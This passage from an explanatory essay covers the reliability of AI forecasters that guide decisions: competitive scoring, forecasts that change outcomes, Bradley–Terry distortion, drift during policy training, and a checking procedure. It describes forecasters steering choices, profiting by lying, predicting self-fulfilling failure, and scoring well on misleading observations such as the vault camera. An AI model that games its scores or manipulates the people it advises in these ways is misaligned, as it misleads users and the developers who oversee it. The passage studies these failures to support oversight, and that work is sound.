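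Hudson's main version also has the decision maker believe the most favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster then claims that A has a 5% chance, the labeler still picks A because the other forecaster gives it 60%, and the first forecaster scores about −0.30. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker picks the best option and the forecasters predict its outcome honestly. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum score can achieve this result. Forecasters earn no extra reward for honesty about rejected options unless the decision maker sometimes chooses at random, but the random choice can exclude catastrophic options.

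Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training on live scores made the model more accurate about the actions it steered the decision maker toward but less accurate about actions overall. The decision maker's results also stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition also stopped the steering in a model that had already learned to steer.

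The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Without that assumption, a forecaster can profit by lying, as an example by Chen and colleagues shows. In their market, a company uses the last forecast to choose between solar and wind power, and each expert is paid for improving on the previous forecast for the chosen option. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. By falsely claiming that wind has no chance, the expert gets the company to choose solar and is paid for correcting the solar forecast.

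Competitive scores can also hide a shared mistake. If two forecasters overrate a product by the same amount, each scores zero, as they would if both were right. Either one would score higher by moving closer to the truth, but a developer who looked only at the scores couldn't detect the error. Different language models often make strongly correlated errors, so developers also need to compare the forecasts with real outcomes.

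### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect what happens after the choice. Suppose an assistant tells learners how likely they are to finish a course, and a discouraging forecast makes some give up. If the true chance of finishing is 20% plus half the forecast, then a forecast of 40% is exactly right and has an average Brier loss of 0.24. A forecast of 0% lowers the true chance to 20%, so it is wrong about one learner in five, but its average loss is lower, at 0.20. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy on learners who see its forecasts would therefore learn to predict certain failure, and half as many learners would finish as with the 40% forecast.

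*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is generally inaccurate. Errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common in the paper's simple simulations. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that don't do so for yes-or-no events.

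Even an accurate forecast can do harm. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the probability that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the forecast is 10%, 60% or 90%, readers' reactions make that the actual probability. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier loss of 0.09, so the score does not favor the 10% forecast, which is more likely to keep the bank open.

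The training method makes a large difference. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods that hold the outcomes fixed while the forecaster learns from them. In the course example, a first forecast of 80% leads 60% of learners to finish. The developer trains the forecaster on those results, so it next predicts 60%, and 50% finish. The next forecasts are 50% and then 45%, approaching 40%, at which the forecast matches the result. If several forecasts would make themselves true, the one that training reaches depends on where it starts, and training doesn't favor the more predictable one.

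Labeling can often avoid the problem. Boeken and colleagues show that a separate forecast for each option has a stable correct answer if forecasts affect outcomes only through the choice of option. Labeling meets this condition if the labeler sees the forecast but the user who carries out the advice does not. If a finished assistant will pass its forecasts on to users, developers also have to test those forecasts when users see them.

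### Comparisons are a poor source of probabilities

Developers who already collect preference labels may want to train the forecaster on comparisons as well. A judge would see two predicted outcomes and pick the one closer to what happened, and the Bradley–Terry formula would turn the choices into probabilities. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can ruin a good forecaster even if the judge is always truthful.

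For example, suppose a parcel arrives on Monday half the time and on Friday half the time. When it arrives on Friday, Wednesday is a closer guess than Monday, and when it arrives on Monday, Wednesday is a closer guess than Friday. Each day therefore wins half its comparisons against each of the other two. The formula can fit these results only by giving all three days the same probability, so it gives Wednesday 33% even though the parcel never arrives that day.

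In the experiment, a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past an object it was not supposed to touch. For each layout, Shi and colleagues ran 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error to find the true probabilities of 12 outcomes. They started with a small language model whose hazard probabilities were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. Training it on comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred in those runs. More comparisons didn't help, because the training formula was fitting them correctly.

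When the training accounted for how the judge made each choice, the same comparisons left at most 1.4 points on such outcomes. Training directly on outcomes also worked. The forecaster trained on comparisons wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%, when used with a safety threshold chosen before this training. Choosing a new threshold removed the resulting loss but required knowing the true outcomes.

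How much the misplaced probability harmed decisions depended on which outcomes received it. When the researchers removed four hazardous outcomes that were physically impossible, about 29 points still went to outcomes that never occurred, but decisions became only slightly worse on average. The study covers one simulated task and one small model, but the parcel example suggests that the problem is more general, since it involves no model.

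### A forecaster goes out of date as the policy changes

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a forecaster's reliability changes while a policy trains on its predictions. The policy proposed changes to how language models are trained, such as a different optimizer. Testing every proposal would have been too expensive. The paper estimates that 25,600 tests on one mid-sized model would cost over $16 million. So GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, read the records of 100 real experiments and predicted how much each proposal would help, and the policy trained on these predictions.

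One version of the forecaster used the same records throughout. For the other, Lin and colleagues periodically tested some of the proposals it rated highest and added the real results to its records. The table compares the predictions with real tests on tasks kept out of training.

| Measure | Fixed records, step 16 | Fixed records, step 128 | Updated records, steps 16–128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between predicted and real relative gains (−1 to 1) | 0.69 | −0.42 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
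| Pairs of proposals ranked correctly | 72% | 37% | 61% to 69% |

By the end, the fixed forecaster ranked proposals worse than chance, so training was pushing the policy the wrong way. The two policies were producing different proposals by then, so another test isolated the effect of the records by using the same proposals for both. At step 96, the forecaster ranked 61% of pairs correctly with the updated records and 46% with the original ones.

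One mistake shows how this happened. The fixed forecaster predicted a clear gain from an optimizer change for a model called NanoChat, but the real result was a clear loss. The policy learned to propose this kind of change, and its share of the NanoChat proposals rose from 30% to 79%. In the other version, the first update included the real result, and the share fell to 8%.

The final policy's average gain was also higher when the researchers tested the highest-rated proposals (17.06 on their scale) than when they tested proposals at random (10.84). Oddly, a forecaster that started with 100 extra random records and never received an update led to a gain of 14.76, so these differences may be partly noise. No labeler took part in this study, because the predictions were the reward. A labeler might have caught some of the bad forecasts, but the studies of automation bias give little reason to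 count on it.

### Forecasts of how people will respond

Many outcomes that labelers care about are other people's reactions, such as whether a landlord agrees to a repair. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) examined how researchers tested models that predict such reactions in 113 works. In 9 of them, the main evaluation measured a real person's response to an action chosen by the system or the experimenter. Only 2 of those 9 also scored a forecast of the response that used no later information. One predicted what learners would do after a randomly chosen tutoring step, and the other predicted how far people would trust a robot after seeing it succeed or fail. None of the 25 works on language models contained such a test.

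Most of the others measured something related, such as whether a system reached a good deal or could tell what someone was feeling. Some predicted the next turn in recorded conversations, which can mislead because people often make a concession when they already expect agreement. A model could learn that agreement follows concessions without learning whether a concession would help in a conversation that is going badly.

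The count covers only one sample of papers. Jiang and Wang found both qualifying studies in a later, targeted search, so there may be others. Still, developers can't assume that a model that writes believable simulated customers also predicts what real customers will do.

### A checking procedure

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment for a negotiation assistant that would provide this test. Their proposal and the results above suggest a procedure that a developer could repeat throughout training.

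1. Isolate the forecaster's inputs. List everything it may read, and leave out the policy's arguments wherever the outcome doesn't depend on them. Then reword some answers without changing what they recommend, and check that the forecasts stay the same. In a side test by Shi and colleagues, merely reordering a description changed a hazard forecast by 2.8 percentage points on average and by 15.6 in the worst case.
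2. Log a forecast for every option before anyone chooses. Log two simple baselines as well: a forecast that ignores which option is chosen, and one that uses only the option's average success rate.
3. Draw a random sample of cases to follow up. Where both options are acceptable, toss a coin to decide which one the user gets.
4. Record the real outcomes under rules written in advance, and keep missing answers separate from failures.
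5. Compare forecasts with outcomes, and do this separately for the options that the current policy favors.
6. Retrain the forecaster on the outcomes with a proper score, and use new cases for the next check.

The fifth step is easy to skip because the overall figures can look good. Suppose 1,000 followed-up answers had forecasts of about 80%, and 790 of them worked. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 were of a kind the policy has recently begun to produce more often, and only 60 of those worked. With 100 answers, chance alone would typically move the success rate by about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is clear evidence that the forecaster overrates this kind of answer. With only 25, chance would typically move it by about 8 points, and the same gap would be weaker evidence.

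Missing answers can hide a gap of this size. If 60 of 100 customers report success, 20 report failure and 20 don't reply, the true success rate could be from 60% to 80%.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. If half of all purchases work out, one that says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between two products. This is why the second step includes baselines. A forecaster that beats the first has learned something about the options, and one that beats the second has learned something about the particular case. Even then, better forecasts may not lead to better decisions. In the tutoring study, a model that predicted learners better led to a less effective teaching strategy.

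A random sample of the policy's current answers gives a fair estimate of the forecaster's error. But for retraining the forecaster, Lin and colleagues' results support adding the answers it rates highest, because the policy's training is about to reinforce them.

Someone also has to decide which outcomes to forecast. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives the example of choosing whether to deploy a software update. Merging "meets target" with "exceeds target" would not change the decision, but merging "minor failure" with "major failure" would. A forecaster could therefore pass a check that counted only failures without ever distinguishing a brief slowdown from lost data.

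### Slow, rare and hidden outcomes

Some outcomes arrive too late for this procedure. If results take six months and the developer updates the policy every month, each check describes a policy that is six versions old. The developer can instead forecast an earlier sign, such as whether someone is still paying into a pension plan after three months, and use older cases to test how well that sign predicts the final result. But a policy trained on the early sign may learn to produce that sign without the final result. It might, for example, recommend contributions so small that people can easily keep them up for three months but save little for retirement. The developer still has to follow some cases to the end, even though those results come too late for the current version.

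Detecting rare harms takes very large samples. If an answer causes serious harm once in 1,000 uses, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 follow-ups will include no case of it. It takes about 3,000 follow-ups without harm to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Under the Brier score, forecasting zero for a 1% risk adds only 0.0001 to the average loss, however serious the harm. Logarithmic loss suits rare harms better because it becomes infinite the first time an event with a forecast of zero happens, but developers then have to stop single cases from dominating the training.

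Deliberate tests can reduce the number of cases needed, but only for dangers that someone has thought of. If a patch might crash for customers with no orders, a developer can run it on a copy of the system with many such accounts and count how common they are among real customers. If it crashes on every such account and one customer in 1,000 has no orders, the developer can estimate the risk without waiting for a real crash.

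Forecasts of hidden outcomes are the hardest to check, because the developer can score them only against what it records. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, a forecaster that correctly predicts a misleading camera image gets a perfect score. The developer can inspect a few randomly chosen cases more closely, for example by opening the vault or having an expert read the whole codebase. If even close inspection can't establish what happened, no scoring rule can ensure that the forecast is truthful about it. Labelers should know that nobody has been able to check that part of the forecast.
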